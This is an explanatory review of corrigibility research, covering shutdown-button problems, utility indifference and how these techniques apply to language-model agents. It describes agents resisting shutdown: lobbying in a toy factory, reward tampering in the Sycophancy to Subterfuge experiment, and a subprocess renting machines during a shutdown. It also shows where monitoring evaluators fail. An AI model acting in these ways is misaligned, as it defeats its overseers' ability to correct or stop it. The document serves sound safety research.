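# Corrigibility and Impact-Penalty Techniques That Assume an Explicit Objective and World Model

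## Agents that plan from a written objective and agents trained as a whole

An artificial agent is corrigible if it does not work against its operators when they try to correct it, change its goal or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to AI research. Correction becomes a problem when an agent is capable enough to foresee it and act accordingly, whereas the owners of ordinary software can stop or rewrite it at will. A related line of research aims at low-impact agents, which finish a task without large side effects.

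Most proposed techniques for making agents corrigible or limiting their impact assume an agent with an explicit objective and world model, both of which a designer can inspect and edit. The leading agents of 2026 are language models, which developers train as single networks. How much of the older work applies to them depends on this difference in design.

### A planner built from separate parts

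The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) defines the agent's utility as the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. Soares and colleagues use a more general utility function, which scores the whole history of a run at once.

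A modular planner keeps three things apart: a utility function that scores outcomes, a world model that predicts what would follow from each action, and a search procedure that combines the two. For each available action the search computes a Q-value, the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

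The sum is over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the expected reward from s′ onward. The planner then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a warehouse robot must choose between two aisles, and the run ends on delivery, so V is zero. An on-time delivery earns 10 and a late one earns 4. The short aisle is clear with probability 0.7, so its Q-value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The long aisle is a little slow but always clear, and always earns 9, so the robot takes it.

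A designer can make the robot choose the other route in two ways. If someone has tidied the short aisle, the designer can raise the probability in the world model to 0.9, and the Q-value becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If lateness hardly matters, the designer can instead raise the reward for a late delivery to 8, and the Q-value is again 9.4. Someone who saw only the new route could not tell which edit had produced it, but the designer can because the robot's beliefs and goals are stored separately.

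Holtman's own simulator is an extreme case of this idealization. Its agent predicts the future by running a copy of the toy universe's physics, so its world model is perfect and it has nothing to learn. A real planner would have to use an approximate model.

### A language model with tools

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turn input text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides language model training into two main stages. Developers first pre-train the network on a very large amount of data to produce a base model. In post-training, they refine that model on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

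The model needs software around it to act on anything beyond the conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, sends the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and puts the results into the next prompt. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing repeats until the task ends, with no person guiding each step.

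Researchers also describe such agents as Markov decision processes, but the shared vocabulary can mislead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as a judge's score for the finished response. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns software-engineering agents, defines the state as the prompt plus all tool calls and their outputs, an action as a whole response that calls a tool, and the reward as 1 or 0 at the end of the run.

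In both cases the transition function P only appends new text to old. It doesn't predict what a command will do to a file system; the environment supplies the result when the command runs. So although the formalism includes P, no module in the agent corresponds to it. Whatever the network has learned about the consequences of its actions is stored in the same weights as what it has learned about grammar and manners. An agent like this, which learns to plan inside one network with no part labelled as an objective or world model, is an end-to-end agent.

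### Why a training reward is not a stored objective

The reward function looks like a better candidate for the missing objective, since in this case somebody did write it down. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a weighted sum of criteria. Task completion is the main one, with smaller terms for matters such as style and the use of specific tools. But this function belongs to the training software. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the relevant family, shows where it enters:

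Δθ = α · R(τ) · Σ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here τ is one complete run, θ is the network's weights, πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gives to the action it took at step t, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The reward is a single number that scales a change in the weights. A run that scores 1 makes each of its actions somewhat more probable, and a run that scores 0 changes nothing. The procedure never copies the formula for R into the network, and the finished agent can run without the formula.

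Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward need not make it seek reward. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, the updates strengthen whatever computations led to the act, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. They don't strengthen thoughts about the button if those thoughts played no part. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so this selection doesn't show that the agent will seek reward. If the goal in every training run is the only red object in view, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors earning reward.

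Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods without an explicit model, such as REINFORCE. Value iteration, by contrast, propagates reward values backward through a table of states until they converge, and the resulting agent does pursue the greatest reward. Turner also does not analyze reinforcement learning on a pre-trained language model, which is the usual case today.

Other researchers think that something close to reward-seeking may well emerge. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) agrees that a trained model need not have reward as its goal, but finds it natural to expect goals close to it. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that this may happen because reward is a simple goal and a model that pursues it needs no extra reasoning to connect a high score with some further aim.

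Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades outputs. Such an agent might do well because it pursues reward. It might instead want long-term power and score well in order to be deployed. Or it might have a bundle of narrow motivations, each suited to one kind of task. All three kinds of agent can earn the maximum reward, but they may act very differently once in use. Someone watching the warehouse robot faced the same uncertainty about its goal, but its designer could inspect the planner. The training reward is therefore evidence about what a language-model agent pursues, but fairly weak evidence where several goals would have earned the same score.

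### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues describe corrigibility in four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

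To make the problem precise they shrink it to a single shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a second function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine these into one function U that meets five requirements:

1. Once someone presses the button, U favors shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
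3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press by other means.
4. U favors building subagents (agents that the first agent builds, launches or delegates to) and successors only so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximizes U_N.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five. Holtman later constructed one for a mathematical model of an agent, using a form of utility indifference. The shutdown button is a deliberately small test case. For instance, it doesn't test honesty in general, which is part of the broader definition.

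### Why an expected-utility maximizer resists shutdown

Suppose an agent that maximizes U learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*, and now want to make the change. The agent evaluates the change using U. A future in which it pursues U* usually scores poorly by U, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change even though it knows what its programmers intended. Shutdown is the extreme case, because an agent that has stopped can do nothing further for U. This gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no fear of death and no wish to survive for its own sake.

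Holtman illustrates the point with a toy car factory. The agent can build ten cars in each of 25 time steps. An electric car earns 1. A petrol car earns 2 until the public decides against petrol cars and presses a button, and −2 after that. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars in a step and use the remaining effort to lobby for a later press.

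Without discounting, an agent that never lobbies earns 6 × 20 from petrol cars and 19 × 10 from electric ones, 310 in all. If it lobbies once and gains one more petrol step, it earns 6 × 20 + 18 + 18 × 10 = 318, because lobbying costs 2 and the extra petrol step earns 10 more than an electric one. Holtman's simulated agent does lobby in this way, and if a single lobbying action can delay the button press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never comes within the factory's lifetime. When a press does come, the agent switches to electric cars at once, which meets the first requirement, but its lobbying fails the second. If the button shut the factory down altogether, so that later steps earned nothing, the same lobbying would gain 18 instead of 8.

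Changing the rewards can remove the incentive only at one exact setting. If the reward for an electric car built after the press is 2, the agent has nothing to gain from a delay and stops lobbying. At 2.5, it starts to lobby for an earlier press, which breaks the third requirement. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent has reason to give up some reward to prevent the press if the payoff for shutdown is too low, and to cause the press if the payoff is too high.

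Soares and colleagues reject penalties as a remedy for unwanted behavior. An agent whose objective penalizes deception still gains if its programmers hold false beliefs, so it has a reason to search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the written definition of deception. The researchers would rather build an agent that never runs such a search.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists three conditions for the argument that agents protect their utility functions. The agent must use a world model and judge possible futures by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how a change to itself would alter its later behavior. Its reward function must not favor the change. A capable modular planner meets the first two conditions largely by design. Agents that learn without a world model violate the first, but a large network might still learn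 to plan internally, so this offers limited reassurance about language models.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the argument to agents that acquire their goals in training. They consider every reward function under which the agent's training behavior would have been optimal. These functions can assign any rewards to states that never came up in training. The agent might later reach such a state, where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it can leave and revisit. If a reward function favors shutdown there, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a revisitable state produces another function that fits the training behavior equally well. Under this new function, shutdown is no longer the best choice if the agent discounts the future only slightly. When there are many revisitable states, the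 functions that favor staying on greatly outnumber those that favor shutdown.

Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this count matters only if training is equally likely to produce any of the functions. Some functions are more likely than others because networks apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one. This is a strong objection to the count, but it does not show what today's training teaches models about shutdown.

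Thorstad also disputes the informal argument. An agent may have several goals, and respect for human wishes may be among them, so even if survival serves one goal, the agent may not pursue it on balance. In the car factory, the reward function would need a term for such respect worth more than 8 per act of lobbying. Soares and colleagues would ask what that term measures and whether a clever planner could satisfy it and still lobby. Nobody writes such a term for a language model, so the dispute shifts from whether anyone can write it correctly to what training has put in its place.

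### What four techniques need from the agent

Four techniques for making a planner correctable or limiting its effects each rely on something that a modular planner can supply. Utility indifference needs an objective that designers can edit, so that they can make the agent expect the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Path-specific objectives need a causal model that designers can query, so that the agent's choices ignore certain causal paths from its actions to an outcome. Impact penalties need predictions of how an action would change the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its task. Quantilization needs a base distribution of actions that people trust to be safe on average and a ranking of those actions by utility, so that the agent can sample at random from the better ones instead of taking the best. A language model readily provides a distribution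 over actions, but that distribution may not be safe on average.

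## Where a language-model agent might hold an objective or a world model

A language-model agent has no module labelled as its objective or world model, but several parts of the agent, or of the software that trains and runs it, serve some of the same functions. A safety technique written for a modular planner could use one of these parts as an attachment point in place of an explicit utility function or world model. How useful that part is depends on whether it exists while the agent acts, whether people can read and edit it, and whether editing it changes what the agent does.

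| Attachment point | Present at run time? | Readable? | Editable? | Does an edit change what the agent does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model or automatic checker | Usually not | Checker: yes. Reward model: only its scores | Yes | Only through further training |
| Learned critic | Usually not | Only its scores | By retraining it | Only through further training |
| Process reward model | If developers add it to a search | Only its scores | By retraining it | Yes, where its scores select actions |
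| Goal in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not always as intended |
| Simulator and evaluator in a search | Only in agents built this way | Prompts, predictions and scores | Yes | Yes, among the proposed actions |
| Next-token distribution | Yes | As probabilities of tokens, not of outcomes | Yes, by filtering or reweighting | Yes, directly |
| Fitted utility function | No, researchers compute it | Yes | Only by retraining the agent | It changes stated choices; other effects are uncertain |
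| Activations | Yes | Partly | Partly | In some simple choices |

### Scores that developers use in training

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers fit a reward model to human preference data, freeze it, and run it once on each complete response to get a single score. An automatic checker is simpler. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, it just tests whether an answer exactly matches the right one. Anyone can read a checker's code to see what it rewards, but a reward model consists of weights, so people find out what it favors mostly by having it score examples.

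Even if people could read a reward model perfectly, they might not find what they want stated separately from how to get it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions often mix a person's final goals with beliefs about how to reach them. The deployed agent also runs without the reward model, unless developers keep it to rank finished answers. When the warehouse robot's designer raised the reward for a late delivery, the robot's next decision changed. The same edit to a reward model doesn't change the agent until developers retrain it, and they can't be sure what it will learn.

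A learned critic looks more like a planner's component. Language models trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, often have an extra output called a value head. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the value head predicts the future reward to expect from the text so far, which is the role of V(s′) in the planner's equation. But the critic's purpose is to make training updates less noisy, and the finished agent doesn't use it to choose tokens. Some agents are trained without a critic, using GRPO, which compares each response's outcome with those of other responses in its group. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) contrasts GRPO with PPO on this point.

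Process reward models score single steps instead of whole responses, and developers do use them at run time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score after step t as a probability:

qₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

This is a Q-value for the step just taken, assuming a correct answer earns 1 and the model continues as usual. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies such a model to data-analysis agents. Its scores can guide a search over candidate steps and serve as a reward in training.

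A technique that needs Q-values could start from these scores, but it would inherit two problems. First, a step that lets the operators halt the run makes a correct final answer less likely, so the scores would favor other steps, much as the objective of the planner in the car factory favored lobbying. Second, the scores are less reliable on unfamiliar material. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* cites the ProcessBench benchmark, on which trained process reward models did worse than ordinary prompted language models outside their training distribution. A shutdown command in the middle of a task may well fall outside that distribution.

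### Whether reward becomes the goal

All of these scores would matter more if training turned the reward into the agent's own goal. Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward adjusts a network without necessarily becoming what the network pursues. In a later essay on the website TurnTrout, he defends this claim against the many readers who thought that "reward hacking" by language models had since refuted it. He argues that the phrase covers two behaviors. In reward optimization, an agent tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, an agent finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of writing the function that should compute them. Nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which the 2022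 essay made no claim about.

Both essays identify a reward optimizer by its behavior, namely that it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The best evidence Turner cites is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to gradually lead its model Claude into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

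That is strong evidence about tampering by that model under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about whether a model might leave the reward function alone and still choose actions for the reward they bring. Turner concedes that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, because different motives can produce the same action. Written reasoning that mentions reward is also ambiguous, since the word may be shorthand for doing well.

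Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before the system knew anything about reward. A pre-trained language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. A published result would refute this prediction if it showed an agent from standard reinforcement learning interfering with its reward signal and choosing reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

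The writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* raises this dispute on the forum LessWrong. Part of the disagreement is about scope, since Turner's argument does not cover an agent that searches over plans for the highest score.

The two views have similar practical consequences for someone who wants to edit the objective. If Turner is right, rewriting the reward function after training has no effect on the agent. If a particular agent does pursue reward, the rewrite could affect it, but only if the agent learned of the change and expected to receive the new reward. Deployed agents usually receive no reward.

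### The goal in the prompt

The harness shows the model a written goal at each step. People can read this text and replace it in seconds, and it clearly affects what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and translate from Chinese. A panel of other language models compared the results without seeing the prompts. When the prompt ended with an appeal to make a strong effort, the panel preferred the result in 76.8% of comparisons, and the effect was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the panel preferred the result in 61.2% of comparisons.

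Finer control through the prompt is harder. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, describes an experiment in which a detailed ranking of values in the prompt improved agreement with the target ranking by 14%, which the researchers called moderate success. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models were meant to follow with those that best fit their choices. The fitted preferences generally predicted new decisions better. So a designer can influence the agent by editing the prompt, but can't assume that it will maximize exactly what the text describes.

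Another objection is to inferring corrigibility from a model's text. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist cites an exchange with GPT-4 as an example of corrigibility. The user announces a shutdown to adjust the model's goals and asks whether that is all right, and GPT-4 agrees. Wentworth, in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, replies that this confuses a symbol with the thing it stands for. The user typed a sentence about a shutdown but did not attempt one, and GPT-4's agreement was only text about not resisting.

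Wentworth then considers a system like AutoGPT, an early agent program that repeatedly prompts a language model to turn a written goal into a plan, then carries out the plan by calling other software, so its text does lead to action. But an operator who wants to stop the system will press a reset button or kill the process without asking permission. The system might detect this in advance, perhaps through a webcam, and a description of the scene would then pass among its planning routines. Its corrigibility depends on what those routines do with the description, not on how the system would answer if the operator asked politely.

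The argument leads to a better experiment, in which a researcher pauses the agent partway through a task and inserts a line such as "the user is trying to shut me down" where new observations normally arrive. The researcher then resumes the run and checks whether the agent plans to allow the shutdown and carries out that plan. Wentworth expected an AutoGPT-like system to pass if it had an instruction to be corrigible, and would count this as evidence of some corrigibility in that system. Passing would not show that the same model is corrigible in a different harness.

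One good reply from commenters on the essay was that a model's answer is still evidence of how it will act, since a model that agrees to a shutdown when asked is more likely to allow one than a model that refuses. Wentworth responded mainly that researchers who measure a model's statements should report the result as a finding about statements and let readers judge how much it implies about actions.

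The other reply is that a language model can only produce text, so in an agent the text causes the action. This is true of text that the harness executes, such as a command to delete a file, but not of an answer that the harness never uses or an early plan that later steps ignore.

Wentworth also doubts that corrigible parts make a corrigible system. Suppose an agent has started many subprocesses to search for a superconductor, and one of them only has to keep enough computers running. When an operator begins a shutdown, the main planner may comply while this subprocess detects that machines are missing and rents new ones. Each prompt in such a system could look harmless on its own.

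### A utility function fitted to choices

Researchers can also infer an objective from a model's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to answer A or B. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked in both orders and combined the counts. They then gave each outcome a utility with mean μ and variance σ², and fitted these numbers so that they reproduced the choices:

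P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The utility formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

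One of their measurements bears directly on corrigibility. They described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and included these futures among the outcomes the model ranked. Larger models tended to give lower utility to reversals of their stronger preferences, as an expected-utility maximizer that protects its objective would. Wentworth's objection applies here, because the models were ranking descriptions of a change that nobody was making. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

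A fitted utility function is a researcher's summary of an agent's behavior, so editing the function does not change the agent. To change the utilities, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also made an open model's choices closely match preset targets for attitudes to risk. Developers could try the same kind of retraining to make a model indifferent to shutdown.

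It is less clear that such an edit affects anything beyond the choices themselves. The Llama model gave its highest-utility answer to 36.6% of open questions before retraining and 30.0% after, so its fitted utilities predicted those answers poorly both times.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' fitted utilities predict their effort. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model was then told that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations showed a clear effect. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. The models did take some account of the stakes, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated cause.

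This supports Wentworth's distinction in a form that is easy to measure. The models' consistent ranking of described outcomes did not motivate their work, whereas a plain instruction in the prompt changed it. The experiment used writing tasks and left out the most capable models of its time, so it doesn't settle how a stronger agent would behave when its actions affect something it ranks highly.

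Models show stable tendencies when their choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and more capable models chose more consistently. Several models also strongly favored one answer position regardless of its content, a bias the researchers had to remove statistically. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) found that preferences predicted donation advice and refusal patterns, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Fitted utilities therefore seem somewhat useful for predicting which option a model will pick, but of little use for predicting how well it will work.

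Most of these methods face the same difficulty as someone watching the warehouse robot, because a choice may reflect a belief as well as a goal. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the two by prompting the model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then fitting the utilities that best explain the decision given those probabilities. The result resembles a planner's division between world model and utility function, but only as a description from outside. According to Wang and colleagues, the preferences this method finds are only moderately coherent.

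### Inside the network: activations and token probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each outcome's fitted utility from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities themselves, so information about the utilities is present in the network at run time.

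A probe may predict a model's preferences without having found a value. If a model prefers mathematics, for example, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict its preferences well. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fits a utility function to choices among 10,000 tasks. To distinguish the two kinds of probe, it proposes changing the context so that the model prefers other tasks. Only a probe that tracks value should still predict the model's preferences after the change.

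Editing a model's activations is a stricter test than reading them. In simple allocation games, researchers have shifted a model's choices toward higher payoffs by adding learned vectors to its activations, which shows that some directions in the activations influence decisions. But a single choice in a game is much simpler than a long task with tools, where a designer would need the edit to hold across thousands of steps without changing anything else.

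Every language-model agent also produces a next-token distribution at each step, and the harness (the software outside the network) can act on it. The harness can reject a proposed command, sample another, or give some options more weight, which immediately changes the agent's action. But the distribution assigns probabilities to pieces of text and contains no separate prediction of the consequences of acting on them.

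It can still hold traces of a value function. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning leaves a signal in the model that can score an agent's individual steps, with no extra reward model. A standard result shows how this is possible. Suppose training maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another on average. The best policy π then satisfies

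β · log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q and V include the penalty. The right-hand side is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy can expect from that state. With β at 0.1, an action that training has made twice as probable has an advantage of about 0.07.

In the paper's tests, scores of this kind identified successful runs better than several trained reward models did. For corrigibility, though, the scores are limited by the training reward they come from. Real training only approximates the best policy, and if no training run included a shutdown, the scores provide little information about one.

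### A web agent that simulates pages before it acts

Developers can put some of the planner's structure back by building a search around the language model. WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, is a clear example. At each step it goes through five stages:

1. A language model reads the task and a screenshot and proposes several actions.
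2. The model reviews the list and drops actions that look irrelevant.
3. A simulator, also a language model, describes how the page would change after each remaining action.
4. An evaluator, again a language model, rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several ratings.
5. The program executes the action with the highest average.

In one illustration from a shopping site, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. It chooses "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8. That score could be the average of five ratings of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If a designer changed the evaluator's instructions so that "Electronics" scored 0.4 and another option scored 0.5, the agent would choose the other option. Here a written objective and a readable prediction determine the next action,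 as in a modular planner.

Changing the simulator also changes what the agent does. On the benchmark VisualWebArena, using 2024 models, an agent that acted without looking ahead completed 17.6% of tasks. WebDreamer completed 23.6% with GPT-4o as its simulator, but only 17.2% with a small general-purpose model in that role. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the evaluator rate the actions alone, most of the gain disappeared.

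The score governs only the choice among actions that reach the fourth stage. Before that, the proposing model selects the candidate actions, writes the exact words of any message or search query, and discards some options that the evaluator never sees. It can also end the task by proposing to stop. If the search looks more than one step ahead, a language model also generates the later actions. Gu and colleagues found that these were often unavailable on the predicted page, and they got the best results by looking only one step ahead.

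Suppose a designer tells the evaluator to give a score of 0 to any action that disables a monitoring tool. The agent will avoid that action if the simulator's short description includes the effect and the list contains a better action. If the description omits the effect, the effect can't lower the score. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, treats their accuracy as the limit on everything built on them. The evaluator's prompt in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) includes a warning that the predicted changes may be wrong. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) checks predictions by having a judge model use them to pick the true next page from several alternatives.

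The parts are also less independent than they look in a diagram of the system. If one language model supplies the proposals, the predictions and the ratings, anything it learned in training can affect all three. An overseer from a different source could supply the ratings, or a penalty to subtract from them, but it would still be choosing from the model's proposals.

A safety technique also can't assume that an agent has a simulator. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* reports that the advantage of having a world model nearly vanishes when agents receive tutorials for their tasks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) finds that agents make poor use of a simulator offered as a tool. Its agentic tasks used the real environment as the simulator, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the failure on those tasks. If simulating outcomes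 brings agents little benefit, developers have little commercial reason to build in a simulator.

If every candidate action is bad, WebDreamer's rule still selects one, even when the evaluator correctly scores them all 0. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a minimum score. When no candidate reaches it, the agent sends the evaluator's reasons back to the proposing model, which tries again. The complete agent, in which the proposing model can also ask the simulator for advice, beat earlier methods by 1.8 percentage points on VisualWebArena and 1.3 on a second benchmark. After a fixed number of rounds, however, the agent executes the best candidate so far even if it scores below the minimum. To use the evaluator as a safeguard, a designer would have to replace that last rule with one that stops the agent or asks a person.

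## Utility indifference and the shutdown button

Utility indifference changes a planner's objective so that the planner expects the same utility whether or not its operators shut it down. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a guard who holds a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI that meant to defect would first try to take control of the detonator. If it valued the explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, it would probably leave the guard alone, because that plan is simpler.

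Designers could simply give the explosion the same utility as defection, but they would have to know what that utility was, and if they knew, they would set it to zero or lower instead. Armstrong's method does not require this knowledge. The designers pick a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the detonator, and adjust the utility function u only in the worlds where X occurs:

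v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

E₁ and E₀ are sets of worlds with the same history up to that point, but X occurs only in E₁. U(E) is the utility the agent would expect if it were certain to be in E. If the agent expects 3 with X and 8 without it, the formula adds 5 to every world with X. The two expected utilities then match, so the agent has no reason to care how likely X is. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes all such methods as simple manipulations that designers could apply even to a reward too complex for people to fully understand.

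### The correcting term

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action a₂. The combined utility function is U_N if nobody presses, and U_S plus a correcting term f if somebody does:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, so it has no motive to prevent one. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from U_S after a press, so it has no motive to cause one. When the programmers press the button, U_S and the subtracted amount cancel on average, which leaves E[U_N | no press; a₁], the same utility the agent expects if they don't press it.

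The agent still shuts down when told to. By the time it sees the button press, a₁ is in the past, so f is a constant. Adding the same constant to every option doesn't change which option is best, so the agent does whatever is best under U_S.

In a very simple setting, designers could work out the right payment in advance. But an agent that wins a lottery suddenly expects more from staying on, and a fixed payment would then be too small. The agent therefore has to compute f itself, which makes heavy demands on its design:

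| Part of the formula | What the agent must have |
|---|---|
| U_N and U_S | Two written utility functions that it can evaluate, add and subtract |
| Press or no press | A reliable signal that tells it which function applies |
| The two expectations | A world model that forecasts both cases for every first action |
| Its behavior after a₁ | A search that predicts its own later choices |

The harness of a language-model agent can register a stop command, which provides the shutdown signal that utility indifference requires. The agent has no ready source for the explicit objective and world model that the method also assumes.

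The world model must also give some probability to both a press and no press. If the agent is certain that somebody will press the button, the expected utility without a press is an average over worlds with probability zero, so calculating it means dividing zero by zero. This is one reason Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change and whose outcome it can't predict with certainty. Armstrong also doubted that people could sort possible worlds into the required sets, and warned that leaving the job to the AI could be dangerous.

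### A worked example

Suppose that an agent gets utility 10 for finishing a task and 0 for shutting down. The programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and the agent can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of utility. The correcting term is 10 − 0 = 10.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Payment of 10 on shutdown | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

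The correction stops the agent from disabling the button. The probability of a press no longer matters, so leaving the button alone is still worth 10 even when that probability is 0.99. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will not give up any U_N merely to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that believes nobody ever will.

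### Why the agent neglects the button

That belief also makes the agent careless about shutdown. Suppose the button is already broken and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 1. If the agent leaves it broken, it finishes the task and gets 10. If it repairs the button, it gets 9 for finishing, and the utility it receives on shutdown also falls to 9, so it leaves the button broken.

A harsher U_S would not help. Suppose the press still reaches the agent, but the faulty mechanism keeps the agent running, and U_S scores that outcome at −1,000. The correcting term becomes 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the total after a press is again 10. The correcting term cancels every penalty that the agent can foresee when it chooses a₁. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on the technique, attributes the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S, which makes the agent's bonus bigger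 the worse it expects to do by U_S.

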